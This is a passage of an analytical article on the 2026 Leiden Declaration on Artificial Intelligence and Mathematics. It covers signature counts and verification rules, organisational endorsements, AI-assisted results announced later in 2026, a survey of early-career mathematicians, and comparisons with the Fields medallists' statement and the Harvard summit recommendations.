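The authors may have asked colleagues, or readers of the early draft, to sign before the release. By then they had statements from some prominent people, so they had clearly approached those people. But the first 150 people could also have signed on the website after it opened. The Declaration gained about 1,350 signatures over the following six days, or roughly 225 a day, so it could easily have gained 150 on the first day.

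In that case the three figures may be the same count taken at different hours, with The Next Web's taken first. This is the simplest explanation, but it is conjecture because none of the reports gives a time. Gizmodo's phrase "by the time of publication" is also ambiguous. It probably refers to Gizmodo's own article, but if it refers to the Declaration, more than 130 people had signed before the public could read it.

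Another possible explanation is that The Next Web, which used the word "verified", counted only people whose identity the declaration's website had checked. Later lists make this less likely. Two copies of the Leiden Declaration's list from November show 200 different people, 100 in each copy. Of these, 150 had signed in with a researcher identifier, 39 had verified an email address, and 11 had no mark of verification. If the proportions were similar in June, about 123 of Gizmodo's 130 signatories would have counted as verified. But The Next Web could have meant a stricter check that moderators carry out by hand, or the proportion verified could have been different among the first day's signatories.

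The website's administrators may also have held back some names for review. They approve low-risk signatures automatically and aim to review the others within 24 hours.

It is also unclear whether these totals include the sixteen authors. If all sixteen signed through the website, they made up nearly half of the 37. Two days later, the Oxford Mathematical Institute (2026) described the Declaration as "signed by 16 international mathematicians", but those sixteen were its authors, and it had far more signatories by then.

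### Growth since June

Later signature counts come from news reports, the website, and *Banach lattices and phase retrieval* (2026), a paper about using AI in mathematical research that mentions the Declaration in passing.

| Date in 2026 | Signatories | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | 37 to more than 150 | Launch-day reports |
| About 8 June | More than 1,500 | Cursor |
| 11 June | More than 2,100 | Harris |
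| 19 June | 2,616 | Stored copy of the Declaration's website |
| August | About 3,000 | *Banach lattices and phase retrieval* |
| 12 November | 4,440 | Leiden Declaration |
| 13 November | 4,443 | Leiden Declaration |
| 24 November | 4,445 | *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* |

Search results give much earlier dates for two of the November copies, 5 June for the one with 4,440 names and 23 July for the one with 4,443. The first date is impossible, because the total was only a little over 2,100 on 11 June. The second would mean that the Declaration had lost over a thousand signatures by August. The November dates fit the count of 4,445 later that month.

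Leiden University's survey of the press gives a total of more than 2,300 signatures. It also mentions an editorial that *Nature* published on 18 June, when the total was probably above 2,500, so the university seems to have used a figure a few days old.

Most of the early signatures came in the first ten days. After that, about 65 people signed each day until 19 June, and far fewer over the summer. Another 1,400 or so signed between August and mid-November, which suggests that interest picked up again in the autumn. Publicity around a separate statement by 25 Fields medallists may be one reason. Tao (2026) announced that statement on 11 September and said that, like the Declaration, it was open to signatures. By late November signing had almost stopped, with five new names in twelve days.

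### The rules for signing

The Leiden Declaration's *Terms of participation* allow anyone aged 16 or over to sign, whatever their profession. Signatories give their name and can add an affiliation or a description of their background. They must tick three boxes to accept the terms, confirm that they have read the privacy notice, and allow the website to display their details. They can also leave a comment of up to 2,000 characters, which a moderator reads before it appears.

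The website has two main ways to check identity. Signatories can use ORCID, a free service that gives researchers a permanent identifier so that databases can tell apart people with the same name, or they can verify an email address at an academic institution. The Declaration's text mentions only ORCID. A badge beside a signatory's name shows which method they used.

Neither badge proves that somebody is a mathematician. Anyone can register with ORCID, and one signatory with an ORCID badge is listed only as "theabbie". An email badge shows that the person has an address at a particular university, but a first-year student can have one too. The website does not check people's stated affiliations against their email addresses. Moderators can award a third badge after confirming someone's identity themselves, for example from a university profile or earlier correspondence with one of the authors.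 They don't publish their reasons in individual cases.

Moderators may reject a signature that they reasonably believe is automated, abusive or in someone else's name. If somebody reports an impersonation and the evidence is unclear, the moderators give the apparent signatory seven days to reply, and remove the name if the dispute is still unresolved. Signatories can withdraw at any time without giving a reason, although copies of their entry may survive in web archives.

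A signature is a public statement of support for the text on the website at the time of signing. The authors have promised not to rewrite that text silently, and they will not automatically transfer existing signatures to a materially different declaration. The archived copy of the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* from 2 June shows the wording that the first signatories supported.

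Under the signing rules, the "150 mathematicians" in several headlines were not necessarily all mathematicians. AFP called the same people "professors", but the website does not ask for an academic rank. Cursor described 1,500 signatories as "scientists", and Harris wrote of "more than 2,100 mathematicians". Most people on the November lists do seem to be in mathematics or a closely related field, but the signatories also include a chemistry professor, a hydrographer, a lead data scientist and undergraduates. The first 150 may have included a higher proportion of professors, particularly if the authors had told their colleagues about the launch.

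### What the signatures say about mathematicians' opinions

A large number of signatures shows that many people cared enough about the Declaration to support it under their own names. It doesn't show what proportion of mathematicians agree, because people chose whether to take part and the website has no way for critics such as Gowers to sign against the text.

Suppose that 20,000 mathematicians had read the Declaration by late November, including all 4,445 signatories. At least 22% of those readers would support it, but the true figure could be as high as 100%, since the other 15,555 might have agreed without signing. More signatures would raise the minimum but reveal little about the readers who hadn't signed. A survey of only 400 randomly chosen readers would be far more informative. If nearly all of them answered, the result would usually be within five percentage points of the true figure.

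Because signing was voluntary, the list could overstate or understate support for the declaration among mathematicians. People worried about AI have more reason to look for a declaration and sign it, and some may sign because colleagues they respect have. But a mathematician who hopes to work for an AI company may prefer not to criticise the industry in public. The list alone isn't enough to tell which effect is larger.

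The comments are better evidence of why people signed, though only a minority left one. Alexandre Borovik, an emeritus professor at Manchester, wrote that the situation was "much worse than described in the Declaration". Gordon Williams of the University of Alaska Fairbanks saw "interesting and exciting opportunities" in AI if people used it responsibly. He was also seeing more journal submissions, and attributed much of the increase to language models. Kirwin Hampshire of the University of Victoria wanted the Declaration to discuss the spiritual and emotional experience of mathematics, which he thought was what AI really threatened. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, told people not to build general superintelligence, on which the Declaration takes no position.

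All four count equally towards the total. Their comments suggest that people signed mainly because they thought mathematicians should respond to AI, and much less because they agreed on how.

### Endorsements by organisations

Organisations cannot sign the Declaration, but they can ask Portegies to publish an endorsement, which the Leiden Declaration website displays separately and does not count as a signature. The same applies to quoted statements of support from named individuals. Journalists often missed this distinction. The Next Web, for example, listed Scholze, Strogatz, Buzzard and Robbert Dijkgraaf under the heading "Who signed it". All four had provided statements, though they may also have signed.

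The website has not always separated individual signatures from organizations' endorsements either. The board of the Mexican Mathematical Society is listed as a single signatory, although groups aren't allowed to sign under the rules. Jan van Neerven, president of the Royal Dutch Mathematical Society, signed as an individual, but his comment is identical to his society's endorsement.

The IMU's endorsement carried the most weight. In a circular letter on 2 June, Sorger told the union's member organisations about the decision without asking for their approval. The letter mentions no vote, so the endorsement shows only what the union's leaders thought.

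In his editorial for the IMU newsletter, Sorger called the Declaration "a timely, serious and balanced contribution" to a discussion that had barely started. He singled out its concerns that unequal access to powerful tools could create new inequalities between countries, institutions and even members of the same department, and that some areas of mathematics could become fashionable simply because AI works well in them. He stressed that the endorsement did not end the debate.

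Ulrike Tillmann, the union's vice president, wrote the statement on the Declaration's website. She welcomed the "new and exciting opportunities" that AI offers but insisted that mathematics should always remain "a profoundly human endeavour". Her tone was much calmer than Agricola's in the press release, though both spoke for parts of the same union.

Other organisations responded in different ways:

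| Organisation | Response |
|---|---|
| European Mathematical Society | Welcomed the Declaration as "timely and important", without saying that it endorsed it |
| London Mathematical Society | Published a neutral summary on 2 June and linked to its own policy on AI |
| Institute for Computer-Aided Reasoning in Mathematics, Carnegie Mellon University | Endorsed it on 24 July as "an important first step" |
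| Mathlib Initiative | Endorsed it in September as a "wake-up call and starting point for a discussion" |
| Royal Dutch Mathematical Society | Endorsed it and embraced its values "wholeheartedly" |

The European society's notice, *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, consists of one sentence and a link to the text. The London society's notice, which has the same title, describes "several potential issues" that the authors raise but gives no opinion on them. The Leiden Declaration's news page correctly lists the London society under announcements. It also lists the Isaac Newton Institute there, although Oxford's notice counted the institute among the endorsers. The page reports support from the Mexican, Turkish and Norwegian mathematical societies and from the Alfréd Rényi Institute in Budapest, without explaining what that support involves.

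The endorsements from the Mathlib Initiative and the Carnegie Mellon institute are notable because both organisations work on formalization, which the Declaration treats cautiously. The institute's support was not entirely new, since its director, Jeremy Avigad, had already praised the Declaration in the press release. The institute called the recommendations "intentionally modest". None of the endorsements quoted on the website, including the IMU's, commits an organisation to carrying out a particular recommendation.

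*Nature*'s editorial gave the Declaration its most prominent support outside mathematics. *Leiden is gaining a reputation for hosting meetings on integrity in science* (Leiden University, 2026) quotes the editors as noting that supporters included both people "deeply sceptical of AI" and others who were much more optimistic. The editors wanted the discussion to "stretch to other fields" and credited the Declaration with recognising the potential of "a transformative technology", a stronger description than its drafters had agreed on.

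The editorial gave the view of *Nature*'s editors, not of the researchers who publish there. *Nature* also has a stake in the recommendation on peer-reviewed publication.

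## What happened to the Declaration after June 2026

The Declaration describes AI and mathematical practice "as of May 2026". By the end of November, AI had helped settle some of the best-known open problems in mathematics. Two other groups of mathematicians had also published statements about AI, each after days of discussion rather than months.

### The congress in Philadelphia

The International Congress of Mathematicians, held every four years, met in Philadelphia in July 2026. Portegies presented the Declaration there on 26 July, and the IMU's Committee on Publishing organised a panel discussion to follow, with Harris among the speakers. Tao had presented the text in his public lecture two days earlier, according to the Leiden Declaration's news page.

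Harris reported in *Mathematics is not rational, really!* that most speakers on a separate panel about AI for mathematics also referred to the Declaration. He was frustrated that people at the congress kept treating AI as a natural phenomenon, when he saw it as the product of decisions by a few very rich people.

Four of the five members of that other panel had signed. The fifth, Bogdan Georgiev, works at Google DeepMind. Harris noted that, as of 31 July, no signatory had listed Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI or Anthropic as an affiliation, and that only Jarod Alper, one of the authors, had listed Google DeepMind, as his second affiliation. He concluded that the industry was hostile to the Declaration, although the AI company AxiomMath was an exception. Some employees may instead have been reluctant to sign a text that asks governments to regulate their employers.

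Harris also told Thomas Hales that he was thinking of forbidding anyone to formalize his future articles. Hales called this irresponsible and suggested that the example would lead to collapsing bridges and crashing aeroplanes. Harris admitted that he could not enforce such a ban. The Declaration asks for consent only before developers train models on mathematical work, but it also notes that they train on formal libraries, so control over training is hard to separate from control over formalization.

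Ten days after the presentation, the European Mathematical Society's Executive Committee announced that it would not formally endorse the Declaration. In a notice dated 5 August, titled *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, the committee cited the range of views among mathematicians and its own members, and wanted more attention to the opportunities AI might create. It still called the Declaration a valuable contribution. Its decision showed less agreement than Harris had described; he thought that anyone at the congress would have seen something close to a consensus. The Edinburgh Mathematical Society, which has the same initials, welcomed the text as "timely and important" in a one-sentence notice with the same title.

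### Who has used the recommendations

The authors wanted journals, societies and funders to write the Declaration's provisions into their own rules. The Declaration's news page lists supporters, lectures and articles, but no journal, department or funder that has done this. Some may have done so without telling the authors. Such cases would be hard to recognise from the rules alone, because many journals already had guidelines on disclosing AI use before June.

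The sphere-packing paper that Baez praised is the best-known example of an individual following the advice on disclosure, but the authors may well have intended to disclose the same things anyway. The paper came out only three days after the Declaration, and its "Statement on AI use", which Baez quoted in full, does not mention the Declaration or use the heading it recommends.

A few discussions have started from the recommendations. From September to November, the Fields Institute in Toronto ran a series of online panels, each of which treated two or three recommendations as practical problems still to be solved.

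The Declaration also made a less noticed recommendation, that professional organisations should prepare to get involved if someone claims a major result "using unconventional means". In September nine mathematicians did something close to this by forming the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, which advises companies on how to present and release mathematical results. The members are unpaid and publish their advice, but have no power over what a company does. They include Ulrike Tillmann, who wrote the IMU's endorsement of the Declaration, and Timothy Gowers, who did not sign it.

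The group, however, grew out of an approach from OpenAI, not out of the Declaration. OpenAI had contacted some of the members about an external advisory board, and they decided to set up an independent group instead. Its first task was to advise OpenAI on releasing a large number of results at once. The Declaration had complained that mathematicians had no recognised role in corporate decisions, and the group gave them a small one at OpenAI's request.

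### What AI has proved since

| Date in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 August | OpenAI announces ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science |
| 8 September | OpenAI announces a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem |
| 21 September | OpenAI reports that an internal model has resolved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem and more than 100 other open problems |
| 6 October | OpenAI releases more than 700 solutions to open problems and, on the same day, a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture |
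| November | A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI |

One of the August results concerns colouring the lines between points. If every pair of points is joined by a line in one of *k* colours, and there are enough points, three of the lines must form a triangle of a single colour. With two colours, six points are enough. The new result shows that the number of points needed grows faster than exponentially as *k* increases, which settles another of Erdős's problems. Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* (2026) lists the result and then says the Declaration came "in the wake of such developments", although the Declaration had appeared two months earlier.

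The Navier–Stokes problem is whether the equations for fluid motion can break down mathematically. It had been open for about 90 years, and it is one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. OpenAI's two announcements may concern different versions of it. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) lists the "forced" problem, in which an outside force acts on the fluid, separately from the "unforced" one. It also lists the Riemann hypothesis, which is about how the prime numbers are distributed.

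The Unique Games Conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate methods is NP-hard, meaning at least as difficult as solving any NP-complete problem. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that OpenAI released its proof of the conjecture with a formal version in Lean. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction.

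### The parts of the text that have aged badly

These results weaken the Declaration's first warning, about plausible but unreliable proofs. By October it was no longer reasonable, as it had been in May, to treat unreliability as the main problem with mathematics written by AI. Models can still produce such proofs, particularly when the person prompting them cannot follow the argument. The Declaration's related warning, about formal statements that fail to capture the intended meaning, still applies.

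The Declaration's slogan "Don't believe the hype" has held up less well. The reason it gives is that technology companies have a strong commercial incentive to overstate what their products can do. That incentive remains, but a policymaker who used the slogan in June to dismiss OpenAI's claims about mathematics would have been badly wrong by September. The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Math Professor Joins Independent Group Advising AI Companies on Research Standards* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, even the company's own mathematicians were surprised by the pace. The advice under the slogan, to consult experts instead of relying on press releases, is still good, because a minister would need a mathematician to explain what a proof of the Riemann hypothesis does and does not make possible.

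The preamble's cautious remark that AI "may already have initiated a significant chapter" in the history of mathematics also looks dated. In October, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) wrote in *Mathematics of the Future* that a language model could produce a decent result within an hour, with little or no human help.

The rule that credit belongs only to humans has also become harder to apply. OpenAI objected that claiming human authorship for a proof "generated entirely by an AI system" would misrepresent both what the system contributed and what human intellectual work is. Harris observed that the company cited the Declaration but seemed to draw the opposite conclusion. The objection is fair, because the Declaration also asks mathematicians to be open about the tools behind their results.

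### The parts that matter more

The Declaration's concerns about attribution, review, access and autonomy apply however good AI is at mathematics, and most of them became more pressing as it improved.

For *Harvard Mathematicians Divided Over AI's Role in Research and Teaching*, Tang and Zhao (2026) interviewed a dozen people in Harvard's mathematics department after the Navier–Stokes announcement. Some complained that AI proofs can lack proper citations and thorough explanations, which makes them hard to evaluate. A Lean proof doesn't fix this, since the kernel checks the logic and ignores where the ideas came from. The Declaration describes models as synthesizing human work, but Moshkovitz's comment complicates that account a little because she saw something new. Even a new construction usually relies on earlier theorems, though, and somebody has to trace them, which is an enormous job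 for 700 results at once.

Access to the most capable AI models has become more unequal. When a company's internal model finds a proof, researchers elsewhere cannot use that model. The Simons Foundation (2026) announced a $15 million effort in October to help mathematicians adapt to AI, but grants cannot buy access to unreleased models.

On autonomy, the Declaration warned that people might choose research questions because they suited automation. The California Institute of Technology planned a Mathathon, to begin on 30 October, at which participants would try to solve open problems by prompting language models. The *Open Letter about the Mathathon* (2026) objected that Anthropic and OpenAI were supplying $2 million in AI credits. It predicted that participants would produce results quickly and leave other mathematicians to spend weeks or months verifying them without pay. The event's format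 and funding both favour problems that a model might solve quickly, which is close to the Declaration's warning.

The sphere-packing paper shows how early-career researchers can lose out even when everyone behaves well. Before it appeared, Baez quoted one of its authors, an anonymous postdoc. A stranger had used ChatGPT to finish the postdoc's project and then joined forces with them. The postdoc thought the result might have helped their career but had become just another demonstration of what AI could do, and doubted it was worth sending to a journal. Baez argued that it should still be publishable if done right, and the collaborators decided at least to post it on arXiv. Their conduct was consistent with everything the Declaration asks of individuals, but its recommendations offer the postdoc very little.

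### The survey of early-career mathematicians

*Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) has the best evidence on how common such worries are. The three researchers thought famous mathematicians with secure jobs had dominated the debate. They first surveyed graduate students in their own department at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). From 17 September to 8 October, they then opened a longer, anonymous online form to graduate students and postdocs anywhere.

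The survey received 268 responses from nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States. Most respondents worked in pure mathematics. About 85% were graduate students, and the rest were postdocs. Of the 266 who answered a question about their plans, 69.9% said that over the previous couple of months they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics.

The survey also supports the Declaration's concern about access. Of the 181 people who said how they paid for an AI subscription, 62% paid at least part of it themselves, and 23% had help from a department or university. The three worries on which optimists and pessimists about AI agreed most were unequal access to computing, the strain on reviewing, and the effects of AI beyond mathematics. One respondent feared that, unless hiring criteria changed, the job market would become a class struggle between people who could afford the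 most powerful models and people who could not. Another had published write-ups of proofs found by AI and considered them good for a CV, but was "not proud of them".

Brandenberger et al. warn that the survey was not a rigorous scientific exercise. They asked colleagues to forward the form to departmental mailing lists, and it also spread through group chats, so nobody knows how many people saw it and ignored it. Worried people may have been more likely to answer. Respondents reported whether their probability of staying in mathematics had gone up or down, but not by how much, so a drop from 90% to 85% counts the same as a decision to leave. They were not asked why it had changed, although the previous question was about AI.

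Almost everyone answered before OpenAI released its 700 results on 6 October, and the Riemann hypothesis was still open. The answers might have been gloomier a month later. The survey asked about the Fields medallists' statement, not the Leiden Declaration, so it cannot show whether younger mathematicians support the Declaration's remedies. It does suggest that the Declaration was right to single out students and early-career researchers as the people most at risk.

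### Two faster statements

The Fields medallists and the participants in a Harvard summit responded to much the same developments but wrote their texts very differently from the Leiden group.

| | Leiden Declaration | Fields medallists' statement | Harvard recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | 16 researchers from several disciplines | 25 Fields medallists | 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry |
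| Time taken | Eight months | About a week | A two-day meeting |
| Route to agreement | Full consensus, after outside comments | Discussion among the medallists | Five working groups, whose findings the report combines |
| Requests | 23 recommendations | Urgent attention from mathematicians, companies and society | Ten main recommendations, with detailed advice on several topics |
| Signatures | 4,445 by 24 November | More than 7,000 by 18 September | Issued as a report, with a link for feedback |

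Tao (2026) posted the medallists' statement in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* on 11 September and explained that it came out of a week of discussions among them. OpenAI had announced its Navier–Stokes result three days earlier, so the discussions probably began before that. Tao regretted that they had no time to consult people as the Leiden group had done, but the medallists considered the matter too urgent to wait.

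They argue that solving a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new understanding, because mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the solution. If companies mass-produce solutions as a benchmark, problems can be solved without anyone gaining that understanding. They also object to rushed announcements that leave no time for a proper write-up or for citing earlier work. The statement calls for urgent action but does not name a company or recommend specific measures, including any changes for journals or departments.

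The mathematicians who wrote it won their medals between 1978 and 2026, and include Tao, Peter Scholze, Pierre Deligne and Maryna Viazovska. Tao's name attracted particular attention because he had long been optimistic about AI. *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline* (Howlett, 2026) reports that Tao now had mixed feelings about the OpenAI promotional video he had appeared in, and thought the situation had got markedly worse.

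Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) puts the number of signatures on the medallists' text at over 7,000 after one week, more than the Declaration collected in almost six months. The medallists' text was easier to sign because it was short and made no specific demands. It also got more attention because 25 Fields medallists were behind it, while the Declaration came from 16 researchers whom most mathematicians have never met.

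They lost breadth among the writers, none of whom was a student or looking for a first permanent job. A wider consultation might have produced some practical help for people in those positions. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argued in reply that the objections would "not age well". He pointed out that mathematicians had already accepted computer-assisted proofs, and arguments too long for any one person to fully absorb. His examples show that the profession can adapt to proofs that are hard to understand, but those changes took decades, and the medallists were worried about the pace.

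The Harvard meeting produced far more practical advice. The university's Center of Mathematical Sciences and Applications (CMSA) brought together 32 mathematicians on 22 and 23 October and divided the subject among five working groups. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that departments stop giving most of the credit to whoever proves a result first, especially when an AI tool could produce the proof with little effort. It also recommends rewarding people who explain proofs, ask good questions, maintain shared libraries or formalize mathematics. It suggests that job applicants could submit explanatory videos and that departments could accept research statements without future plans, since few people can now predict which problems will still be open.

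Harvard CMSA recommends that committees value the expertise people gain from independent proofs and partial progress, even when AI-generated work overlaps with theirs. This applies directly to the sphere-packing postdoc. The Declaration identified the threat to hiring and recognition but gave hiring committees no advice on how to respond. The Harvard report also recommends that the profession preserve ways to contribute that don't depend on AI. Like the Declaration, it holds authors responsible for their papers even when software has checked them.

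The two texts differ most over industry. The Harvard report recommends "sustained partnerships" between universities, companies and government, whereas the Declaration calls for publicly funded laboratories that are independent of industry and for mathematicians to be selective about partners. The Harvard group included people from industry, while the Declaration lists only university affiliations for its authors. None of the ten main Harvard recommendations mentions military uses, surveillance or consent for training data. This narrower focus and the choice to write mainly about things that mathematics departments control probably made it easier to agree on details in two days. Dividing the work by topic may also have spared the participants from debating every sentence together.

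Reaching full consensus across several disciplines took more time than later groups thought they had. If the medallists had started on the day of the Navier–Stokes announcement and taken as long as the Leiden group, their statement would have appeared in May 2027. But the slow process produced a text that covers copyright, public computing and the ethics of research as well as the academic profession, and much of it still applied after a change in AI that came sooner than its drafters had expected.

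Dutch mathematicians have since taken a different approach, seeking criticism of a draft before finalising it. Christoph Brune and Tim van Erven, who chair AIM, a Dutch group for AI and mathematics, published their draft vision on 27 November. AIM's *AI4Math Workshop* (2026) invited mathematicians from across the Netherlands to discuss it in Amsterdam on 4 December, and named the Leiden Declaration and the medallists' statement as starting points. The first topic on its list was "Affirm the humanity of mathematics", which closely resembles the Declaration's heading "Affirm the humanity of authorship". In their introduction, Brune and van Erven insist that humans must remain responsible for understanding a result and standing behind it, but not that a human must get the credit for finding it.
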